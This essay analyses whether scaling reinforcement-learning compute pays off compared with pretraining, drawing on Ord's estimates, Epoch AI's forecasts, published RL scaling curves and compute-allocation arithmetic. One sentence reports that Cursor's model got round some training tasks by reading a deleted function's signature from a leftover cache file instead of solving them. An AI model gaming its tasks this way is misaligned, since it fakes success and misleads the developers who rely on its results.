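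The choice of measure also affects how a developer should pretrain. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines pretraining and repeated sampling in one scaling law, using either loss or pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When the compute budget includes sampling, the best plan is to train a much smaller model on far more text than usual. The gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute therefore depends on how the developer divides it between model size and training text, and on how many attempts the finished model will make.

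The curves also have different shapes. Pretraining loss follows a power law, while Khatri and colleagues found that RL performance levels off at a ceiling. Near that ceiling, r grows without limit, so Ord's factor of two can hold only in the middle of the RL curve.

### Whether pretraining still buys as much

Ord's comparison uses the pretraining gains made from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and he doubts that developers can still get such gains. His Forethought essay cites reports from unnamed employees that scaling well beyond GPT-4 had brought only modest improvements, possibly because high-quality text was running out. He allows that the scaling laws for loss may still hold, but he claims that developers can no longer get large practical gains by rapidly adding compute.

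OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the model disappointing. It also quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But coding ability depends heavily on what developers do after pretraining, so one weak coding result is little evidence about pretraining as a whole.

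Company-specific problems may also explain part of the slowdown. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and has since fixed its problems with pretraining. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that pretraining was not dead. He said that when progress hit a limit, OpenAI had "always found some kind of technique", through engineering or research, to get past it. Chen has an obvious interest in saying so, and his remark partly supports Ord, whose complaint is about how much capability compute adds without new techniques.

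Anthropic's experience in 2026 is more encouraging for pretraining. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd notes that Claude Mythos cost about five times more to use than its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. Todd lists an unusually large increase in training compute as one possible explanation for the jump in its scores, along with faster research and Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss on private code has also fallen, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76. Both better methods and more compute contributed to that fall, so it doesn't show how much was gained from each tenfold increase in compute.

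RL compares better with pretraining if pretraining has become less productive. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute now gives half the gain it did before GPT-4, a hundredfold increase would give half a GPT generation. On Ord's other assumptions, RL could match that gain with 1,000 times more compute instead of 1,000,000. A full generation would still take 1,000,000 times more RL compute, but it would also take 10,000 times more pretraining compute.

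Kaplan, at least, treats RL as a practical substitute for pretraining. When OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining alone would lead companies to scale up RL instead. Kaplan didn't say how much RL compute it would take to replace a given amount of pretraining compute, but companies would have little reason to switch if RL were as unproductive as the millionfold estimate implies.

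## How reinforcement learning's small share of compute kept it cheap

A tenfold increase in RL compute can add little capability and still be worth the money if RL makes up a tiny part of training costs, as it did for years. Epoch AI estimates that until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Developers could therefore increase RL compute many times over without spending much more on each model.

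### The cost of a tenfold increase

Suppose a developer uses P units of compute for pretraining and R units for RL. The total is T = P + R, and the RL share is s = R/T. If the developer multiplies RL by k and leaves pretraining alone, the new total is P + kR, which equals T + (k − 1)R. Dividing by T gives the cost rule:

growth in total training compute = 1 + (k − 1)s

| RL share before | Total after 10× more RL | RL share after 10× more RL | Total after 100× more RL |
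|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× | 9% | 1.99× |
| 10% | 1.9× | 53% | 10.9× |
| 50% | 5.5× | 91% | 50.5× |

Each tenfold increase in RL compute moves a developer roughly one row down the table. If RL starts at 1% of training compute, the first increase adds 9% to the total, the second nearly doubles it, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. After that, RL makes up almost all of the total, so another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten.

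A chart that plots performance against RL compute doesn't show how much each doubling adds to total training compute. On o1's training chart, doubling RL compute raised the AIME score by about 5 percentage points. A developer that used 1% of its training compute for RL could get that gain by increasing its total by 1%, while one that used 50% would need to increase its total by 50%.

### Amodei's crossover point

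Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic about scaling RL in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". Companies were already working to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Amodei also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If pretraining cost $30 million, raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million would increase the total by 3%. Raising it from there to $300 million would multiply the total by more than ten. The spending Amodei expected would therefore eliminate the discount he described, as he seems to have known. He called the moment a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models, provided they started from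 a strong pretrained model.

OpenAI's decisions in 2025 fit this account. Epoch AI thinks the company trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because extra compute brought better returns in post-training than in pretraining. In its rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new techniques could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using older techniques.

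Epoch AI also judged that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's estimate that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth a thousandfold increase in RL compute is far less favourable to RL. But the disagreement hardly mattered for OpenAI's choice, because at the older proportions tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million and tripling pretraining an extra $400 million. Even if tripling pretraining gave three times the gain, as Ord's figures imply, tripling post-training would give over 30 times as much gain per dollar.

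### Gains available only once

Ord accepts that RL was a good use of compute, but attributes this entirely to how little compute RL used at first. In his example, a company increases its RL compute tenfold, which raises its total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining, or by about 9%. If this improves the model as much as tripling the length of every answer would, the company avoids a threefold rise in the cost of serving its users.

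A company can go from spending almost none of its training compute on RL to spending a large share only once. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled RL up roughly a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He estimates that the next millionfold increase would multiply that total by a million.

The cost rule gives half that figure for a company at parity, where RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, because only the RL half of the compute grows. This hardly helps, since Ord's imagined data centres would still hold 100 billion processors instead of 200 billion. His electricity figure, five years of world production, implies that one training run of Grok 4 used as much electricity as the world generates in a little over two and a half minutes.

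The millionfold increase already achieved is less certain than the one ahead, because it depends on where the count begins. One-millionth of a $250 million RL run is a $250 run. Nobody has trained a leading model with so little, and the first few tenfold increases from there would be cheap under any theory of scaling. The 10,000-fold range on the o3 chart, where OpenAI reported scores, is the more informative part of Ord's history. If o3's RL used 10% as much compute as its pretraining, OpenAI covered that entire range with a 10% increase in total compute.

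Ord still expects another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 from scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times, after which he expects scaling to stop being cheap. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, those steps would multiply total training compute by 5.5 and by about 50. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the smaller step takes 15 months and the larger one nearly three years.

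### From DeepSeek-R1 to Grok 4

How much of the advantage remains depends on RL's actual share of compute, which most developers other than DeepSeek keep secret. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, RL on 512 H800 processors took about 198 hours for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and about 80 hours for R1 itself. R1-Zero's run therefore took roughly 101,000 processor-hours. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.66 million processor-hours, as calculated in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute.

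R1's own RL was smaller still, at about 1.5%. But DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to prepare R1's first training examples, so R1 relied on both runs, which together amount to about 5%.

Epoch AI had earlier used a much higher estimate for R1, about 20% of pretraining compute, which assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL. The published settings rule this out for R1-Zero, which made about 5.3 million attempts. Even if every attempt had run to twice the initial length cap, the total would be about 350 billion tokens. The processor-hours are better evidence, although they measure FLOP imperfectly because RL may keep the hardware less busy than pretraining does.

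Other open models had smaller shares. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 processor-hours of RL, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of its original base model. Epoch AI estimates less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Before RL, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft trained its model on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models therefore gained some of the benefits of other developers' RL, so their shares show little about how much RL compute a frontier developer needs.

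OpenAI has disclosed that RL compute increased tenfold from o1 to o3, but not the starting amount or the total. Ord reports that o3's RL is widely believed to have used much less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP that went into pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's RL used between 10% and 200% as much compute as its pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 1.8 at the low end of that range and by 7 at the high end. The range is too wide to show whether OpenAI could still scale up RL tenfold with only a small increase in total compute.

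Grok 4 is the first prominent model whose developer indicated that RL used roughly as much compute as pretraining. The evidence is Ord's reading of a bar chart in xAI's launch video. xAI's written announcement gives no such figure, and its phrase "at pretraining scale" could refer to the size of the cluster as easily as to the compute used.

The size of the jump is better documented. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Stephanie Palazzolo of the news site The Information reports that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. If the chart is accurate and both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, RL rose from 10% of that amount to 100%, and total training compute rose by a factor of 1.8. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by 5.5.

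Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If half of that went to RL, RL spending was $250 million and took about six months to reach the "hundreds of millions" that Amodei had foreseen. Another tenfold increase in RL compute at the same prices would bring the cost of one model to $2.75 billion.

### Disclosures since late 2025

In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. It also argued that open models received too little post-training compute, which limited their performance on hard tasks. The post-training figure covers more than the final RL run. DeepSeek first used RL to train specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then trained the final model on data from these specialists before giving it further RL.

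If DeepSeek measured the 10% against the original pretraining of V3, the budget was at least 266,000 processor-hours, nearly twice what R1 and R1-Zero used together. Because the 10% is a minimum and newer models need less compute to process long texts, this is a lower bound on the growth in RL. Still, it is not evidence that DeepSeek had matched the tenfold increases at OpenAI and xAI.

Cursor, the company behind a coding tool now called Grok Build, trained Composer 1.5 from the same base model as Composer 1 but with 20 times as much RL, according to the digital-marketing firm Digital Applied. The firm also reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of the post-training was RL, and it used about as much compute as pretraining, then RL for Composer 1 had used about 5% as much as pretraining, and the twentyfold increase less than doubled total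 compute.

According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into "additional training and RL". The other 15% went into Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Cursor used as its base. The 85% is an upper limit for RL, because Cursor also continued pretraining the model. Cursor's Sasha Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* (2026) that the previous version, Composer 2, went through a similar stage on code-heavy text before its RL began.

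| Model | RL or post-training, relative to pretraining | Basis | Total compute after 10× more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | Outside estimate | under 1.001× |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | Developer's processor-hours | under 1.09× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Developer's processor-hours | 1.3× |
| GPT-5 | 10% to 200% | Outside estimate | 1.8× to 7× |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | Developer's bar chart | about 5.5× |
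| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10%, all post-training | Developer's statement | over 1.8× |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100%, all post-training | Second-hand report of developer's statement | over 5.5× |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570%, including continued pretraining | Developer's statement | about 8.7× |

The models in the table differ greatly in size, so the table doesn't show a single industry trend. Composer's share is high partly because Cursor makes a specialised coding product. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic matter most to the dispute, but the table includes only one of them, GPT-5, and its figure is an estimate. In November 2025, Ord guessed that none of the three companies had quite reached parity but that they were probably close.

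### Whose total counts

The cost rule treats pretraining and RL as parts of one budget, which can mislead when different companies pay for them. Moonshot had already paid to train Kimi K2.5 and released it openly, so Cursor got the base model for free. Almost all the compute Cursor bought went into further training, so scaling up that training raised its compute bill almost in proportion.

Cursor evidently thought RL was still worth paying for long after it had stopped being cheap. Composer 2.5 beat Composer 2, which had the same base model, by between 6 and 11 points on three coding benchmarks. Cursor doesn't say how much more RL compute it used, and it also changed its methods, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much capability each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. They do show that Cursor was still improving its model through further training at that stage. It probably spent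 a modest amount by the standards of the largest developers.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) announced the company's next step, a significantly larger model trained from scratch with SpaceXAI on ten times more total compute. A company has more reason to invest in a new base model once RL no longer takes up a small share of its compute, as Ord's argument would predict. But Cursor had also just gained access to a cluster equivalent to a million H100 processors, which is reason enough to train a bigger model.

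For the largest developers, the training run is itself a small part of a bigger budget. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of research and development compute spending at three companies. It has cited a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on such compute in 2025. Suppose a developer with that budget trains a model for $500 million, half of it on RL. Increasing RL tenfold would multiply the cost of the run by 5.5 but add $2.25 billion, or 25% of the research budget. Increasing it a hundredfold would add almost $25 billion.

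This makes the next tenfold increase easier to afford than the cost rule suggests, which fits Ord's expectation of another jump or two. The advantage would shrink if developers had to scale up their experiments along with the final run. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the parallel experiments needed to choose problems, rewards and techniques could cost far more than the main RL run.

### Epoch AI's forecast of convergence

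In May 2025 Epoch AI argued that RL compute could grow quickly only while it was a small share of training compute. If it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of about four. Epoch AI thought that progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

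The forecast started from the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 that later proved too high. It put R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs at over 10²⁶, a gap of roughly 170 times. With RL growing tenfold every four months and the largest runs growing fourfold a year, the gap would close in December 2025, about 11 months after R1's release. Lowering R1's RL share from 20% to 3.75% widens the gap to nearly 900 times, but because the forecast assumes exponential growth, this delays convergence only until about April 2026.

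xAI may have got there sooner. At the price Epoch AI used for DeepSeek-V3, $250 million would buy a little over 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok 4's RL alone could have matched the size of the largest complete training runs only two months after the forecast. This calculation relies on a bar chart and a rough cost estimate. Cursor's post-training compute passed that of its base model in early 2026, though at a smaller scale. DeepSeek's minimum of 10% is compatible with a much slower climb.

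If xAI's chart is to scale, the forecast was right for at least one frontier developer, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it was right for the others. Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2025 and reached a similar conclusion based on cost. It argued that tripling post-training would soon mean almost tripling the entire training budget, so post-training probably couldn't keep growing at the previous year's rate for much more than another year.

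### Slopes from an immature method

Ord's critics can also argue that because RL used such a small share of compute, nobody yet had much reason to make it efficient, so the slope on OpenAI's 2024 charts may describe a crude version of it. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI's newer post-training techniques were not mature enough to use at GPT-4.5's scale even in 2025. xAI reports that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times more efficient for Grok 4. Khatri and colleagues found that RL methods differ in the highest performance they can reach, and that some that look best with little compute fall behind with more.

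This is a good reason to distrust the old slope, but it doesn't show that the true slope is steeper. A sixfold gain in efficiency would add about 12 points on AIME at Ord's slope, but it may only raise scores at a given amount of compute, without changing how fast they rise as compute grows. OpenAI presumably improved its methods between o1 and o3, yet o3's scores rose with compute at about the same rate as o1's.

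Early RL also had a large stock of problems at a useful level of difficulty, which later RL lacks. Cursor found that its model came to solve most of the problems it was given during training, so Cursor had to select and create harder tasks throughout the run to keep the model improving. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. The model learned to get round some of these tasks. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working out the answer.

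Once RL is half of training compute, the capability gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute matters far more than it did when RL was 1%. Starting from an equal split with pretraining, the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute that Ord derives from o1's charts would raise total training compute about 5,000-fold. If better methods have doubled the gain per tenfold increase, the same improvement takes 100 times as much RL compute and about 50 times as much total compute.

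## Scaling curves measured in published reinforcement learning runs

In his estimates, Ord assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute keeps adding about 15 points on AIME. Several research groups have since published more detailed RL training curves than OpenAI's. In their runs, the gain per tenfold increase varies with the training recipe, the model, the problems and the amount of compute already used.

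Khatri and colleagues ran the most systematic of these studies, largely at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model on about 52,000 maths problems and measured its average pass rate on 1,000 similar held-out problems every 100 steps. They combined the training options that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL.

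### The slope along a single run

The longest ScaleRL run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and followed the S-curve introduced earlier:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

For this run the fitted values were a midpoint, C_mid, of 10,909 GPU-hours, a steepness, B, of 1.70 and a ceiling, A, of 64.5%.

Suppose the starting pass rate, R₀, was 24.5%, which leaves 40 points to gain. After 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 ÷ 50,000)^1.70 is 0.075. The run has then made 1 ÷ 1.075 = 93% of its total gain, and the pass rate is 24.5 + 0.93 × 40 = 61.7%. The same calculation gives the value of a tenfold increase from different starting points:

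| RL compute before | RL compute after | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 GPU-hours | 20,000 | 26.6% | 54.0% | 27.4 points |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 32.9% | 61.7% | 28.8 points |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 43.0% | 63.6% | 20.6 points |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 54.0% | 64.2% | 10.2 points |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 61.7% | 64.4% | 2.7 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 63.6% | 64.5% | 0.9 points |

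A different starting pass rate would scale all the gains by the same factor. The slope is about 2.3 × B × (A − R₀) × f × (1 − f) per tenfold increase in compute, where f is the share of the total gain already made. The slope peaks when f is 50%, falls to about a third of its peak at 90%, and is less than a tenth of its peak at 98%.

So with the same recipe and model, ten times more compute can yield 29 points or 1 point. Near the ceiling, returns are far worse than Ord's constant slope implies. If the fitted ceiling is right, no amount of further training with this recipe and these problems would take the model to 70%.

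### Forecasts from the first half of a run

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to forecast the rest of the run. The measured pass rates closely matched the forecast. Forecasts for smaller runs, fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and extended to 16,000, were also accurate.

These tests were easier than they sound because most of the gain came before the period being forecast. The long run had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, so on the assumptions above only about two points remained to be forecast for the second half. The standard ScaleRL run had made about 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours. The forecasts are good evidence that the runs were levelling off, but they don't show that anyone can predict a ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

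The estimated ceiling also depends heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining loss, to the same data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling fell to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases. Ord's figure of 10,000 times more RL compute for o1 requires a ceiling near 100%, and OpenAI's data points are far too few to establish one.

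### Choices that raise the ceiling

Some of the largest differences between recipes came from seemingly minor details. An RL system usually generates attempts with one program and updates the model with another. Rounding differences cause the two programs to compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update relies on the ratio of those probabilities. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

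The loss type, the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes, had a similarly large effect. DAPO, a popular formula, drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, while CISPO keeps the token but limits its weight. Switching from DAPO to either CISPO or a third formula, GSPO, raised the ceiling substantially. The choice of cut-off in DAPO also changed the ceiling.

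Other choices mainly affected how quickly the run approached its ceiling. The clearest example is continuing to generate new attempts while the model updates, which leaves fewer processors idle. Khatri and colleagues report the same kind of effect for most ways of averaging the loss, scaling the advantages and penalising long answers.

The distinction was less clear in tests of the finished recipe, which reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the versions had ceilings within two percentage points of each other, which is about the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe. Going back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so that getting from 10% to 90% of the total gain would take a 12-fold increase in compute instead of a 9-fold one. Lower numerical precision also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter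 model, though it still hurt a larger one.

The early comparisons therefore probably exaggerate how much any single choice matters. They started from a recipe that became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a change that prevents a breakdown can look like a change that raises a fundamental limit. Longer answers, larger batches and a bigger model raised the ceiling even with the finished recipe:

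| ScaleRL run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but delayed the midpoint more than fourfold. With the starting pass rate assumed above, the run with larger batches would overtake the standard run only after roughly 40,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared them at 10,000 would choose the standard run despite its lower ceiling. Longer answers also require more compute at inference.

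### Larger models and steeper curves

The larger model in the table is Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. But a larger model generally takes more compute to pretrain, and Khatri and colleagues left a joint scaling law for pretraining and RL to future work.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of size more fully. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on maths problems and fitted a power law to the error rate L, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong:

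log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the height of the line, and k(N) is its slope. The slope rises with size as k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N), where K_max is the maximum slope and N₀ is the number of parameters at which a model reaches half of it. In the experiments, the improvement from increasing model size slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because each of its training steps used less compute. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models.

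Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If that fraction were a fifth, a model's error rate would fall from 50% to 40%, then 32%, then about 26%. Its accuracy would rise by 10 points, then 8, then about 6. Part of the flattening on an accuracy chart can therefore occur because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, even while the error rate keeps falling by the same fraction.

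The law can't hold indefinitely for a model that levels off well below 100%, as the 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL model did, so it describes only the range before that happens. The finding relevant to the dispute with Ord is that a slope measured on a small model probably understates the slope for a larger one, although extra size brings less and less improvement.

### Epoch AI's comparison with GRPO

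Epoch AI cites the ScaleRL study as evidence that Ord's slope may be out of date. In a chart comparing ScaleRL with several earlier recipes, including the GRPO algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, Epoch AI reads ScaleRL's slope as more than twice as steep. Doubling o1's slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase in RL compute to 100-fold.

But the comparison may not apply to OpenAI. In the tests by Khatri and colleagues, GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were running past the length limit. Some of the gap therefore comes from that instability. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's training had similar problems.

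Epoch AI notes that the study used far less compute than o1 and o3. The gap is even larger for the latest models, since the cluster xAI used for Grok 4 supplies 100,000 processor-hours every half hour. The study shows that the recipe can change the slope a great deal, but not how steep the slope is for a frontier developer.

Epoch AI expects that much of the improvement since o1 came from better and more varied training tasks. The ScaleRL comparison can't test this, because every recipe used the same maths problems.

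### Straight lines from Meta and Microsoft

Two large companies reported in 2026 that their RL gains grew linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows this on the training problems for both pass@1 and pass@16, the success rates with one attempt and with up to 16. Accuracy also improved smoothly on separate tasks not used in training.

The rise in pass@16 is encouraging, because RL could have raised pass@1 just by making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. But Meta measured compute in training steps, and some steps can use more compute than others. If the compute per step doubles whenever the number of steps grows tenfold, ten times as many steps take 20 times as much compute. A slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in steps is then 7.7 points per tenfold increase in compute.

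The compute per step probably varied. Meta penalised long reasoning during training, and on AIME the model first improved by thinking longer, then shortened its reasoning sharply, then lengthened it again. Without the compute per step, Meta's line can't be compared with the slopes in OpenAI's charts.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports similar straight-line gains over thousands of steps on a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion total parameters. This is evidence that RL can keep improving a large model for a long time. The model had not been trained on any worked reasoning before RL, and the finished version scored 97% on the 2025 AIME.

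The curve combines the effect of more RL compute with the effects of longer answers and better pretraining. Microsoft AI raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so the later model could use up to 16 times more inference compute. When training collapsed or a better pretrained model became available, the team trained a fresh copy on successful answers from the earlier run and continued from there. The curve realistically shows what a developer gets from a sustained RL programme, but it is a poor measure of what ten times more RL compute adds by itself.

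A straight-line fit is also little evidence of how the curve continues beyond the range used to fit it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) that S-curves and straight lines can be almost indistinguishable within that range and then separate.

### Dividing a sampling budget

Even with the algorithm, model and problems fixed, a developer must decide how to spend the compute that generates attempts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They counted compute in attempts:

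total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

A run of 512,000 attempts could consist of 1,000 steps with 32 problems and 16 attempts at each problem, or 125 steps with 32 problems and 128 attempts at each. The first plan updates the model more often, while the second gives a more reliable signal at each update.

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget. Runs with few attempts improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many improved more slowly at first but ended up higher. The number of problems per step mattered less, as long as it was large enough to keep training stable. Consistent with this pattern, Microsoft AI used 128 attempts per problem in its long run, compared with 16 for ScaleRL and DeepSeek-R1.

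Extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, while on hard ones they helped it find rare correct solutions and so increased the number of problems it could solve at all. But the best number of attempts was lower for hard problems, because the model learns nothing from making many attempts at a problem it never solves.

The gains from more attempts also had a limit. With 6,000 training problems, performance improved up to 512 attempts per problem, and increases up to 2,048 brought no further benefit. With 500 problems, the limit was 256, and 512 attempts led to overfitting, in which the model improves on its training problems but gets worse on new ones.

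A single run can flatten because its settings suit a smaller compute budget. The best achievable curve consists of the highest points from many runs, each with settings chosen for its budget, and it can keep rising after any one run has levelled off.

The same effect may help explain a difference between the o1 chart and ScaleRL. If o1's scores follow an S-curve from 0% to 100% on which ten times more RL compute doubles the odds of success, B is only 0.3. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain would then take about two million times more compute, compared with 13 times for the longest ScaleRL run. ScaleRL's steeper curve means that its scores rise faster but level off sooner. OpenAI may have changed its settings, problems or answer lengths as it scaled up, which would stretch the gains over a much wider range of compute.

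### Ceilings that depend on the training problems

All the ScaleRL runs reused their training problems. In most of the smaller experiments, one pass through the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 16,000-GPU-hour run went through them about ten times, skipping those the model had already mastered. This repetition probably did little harm. Tan and colleagues found that, for a fixed total amount of training, using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting.

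A lack of variety in the training problems seems to matter more. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 points. Training instead on 400 new kinds of task raised the score by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, over 20 times as much per GPU-hour.

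The new tasks included sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. A program generated the problems and made them harder whenever the model got at least 90% of the hardest current ones right. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of task, and each increase improved performance on 50 kinds they had never practised. A single kind of task can supply unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of tasks.

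The original model therefore plateaued at least as much because of the problems it was trained on as because of the limits of RL. This supports Epoch AI's view that better tasks can make RL more productive. It also fits Ord's concern about how little compute achieves by itself, because the researchers had to build all 400 kinds of task by hand. They had tried using leading AI models to build them, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help.

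Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, automated part of this work for formal proofs, which a computer can check. Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote easier versions of theorems it could not yet prove, practised on them, and then returned to the originals. A copy of the model scored each new problem for relevance and clarity, because without that check the problems became long and convoluted and stopped helping. They fitted the same S-curve as Khatri and colleagues and estimated that their method's ceiling was 7% higher than their best ordinary RL method's.

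That estimate is for the share of about 3,300 training theorems that the model proved at least once, so it doesn't measure performance on new problems. Bailey and colleagues also treat fitted ceilings only as a supplement to long runs. They compared three ordinary RL methods, and CISPO, the formula that Khatri and colleagues chose for ScaleRL, came last because the model's attempts became too similar to one another. Which recipe has the best curve may therefore depend on the set of problems.

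## How best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Even if a tenfold increase in compute adds much less capability in RL than in pretraining, a developer should still spend some of its compute on RL, because both stages have diminishing returns. If a developer has spent a billion dollars on pretraining and almost nothing on RL, the next ten million will usually add more capability in RL. The best split depends on how much capability each stage gains from a tenfold increase in compute.

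### The best split when the gains add up

Suppose a developer divides a fixed budget C into P for pretraining and Q for RL, and the gains from the two simply add:

score = constant + a × log₁₀(P) + b × log₁₀(Q), with P + Q = C

Here a is the gain from ten times more pretraining compute and b is the gain from ten times more RL compute. Moving a little compute from pretraining to RL lowers the score in proportion to a/P and raises it in proportion to b/Q. At the best split these two effects cancel, so Q/P = b/a, and

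RL share = Q/C = b ÷ (a + b)

Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute between training and inference has the same form. Ord's millionfold estimate implies that b is a third of a, which gives RL 25% of training compute. Ord doesn't make this calculation, which combines his ratio with the assumption that a given increase in RL helps equally whatever the amount of pretraining.

The best share for each stage doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so both should grow in proportion. Each tenfold increase in the total then adds a + b, a third more than a tenfold increase in pretraining alone. A gain the size of a GPT generation takes 32 times more compute for each stage this way, instead of 100 times more if only pretraining grows.

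The best split is also forgiving. With Ord's ratio, a developer that chooses a different share needs the following amount of extra compute to reach the same score:

| RL share | Extra total compute needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 25% | none |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 73% |
| 90% | 229% |

An equal split, which xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4, therefore wastes little compute even if Ord is right about the slopes. The formula is unreliable at the extremes, since it gives a score of minus infinity with no RL.

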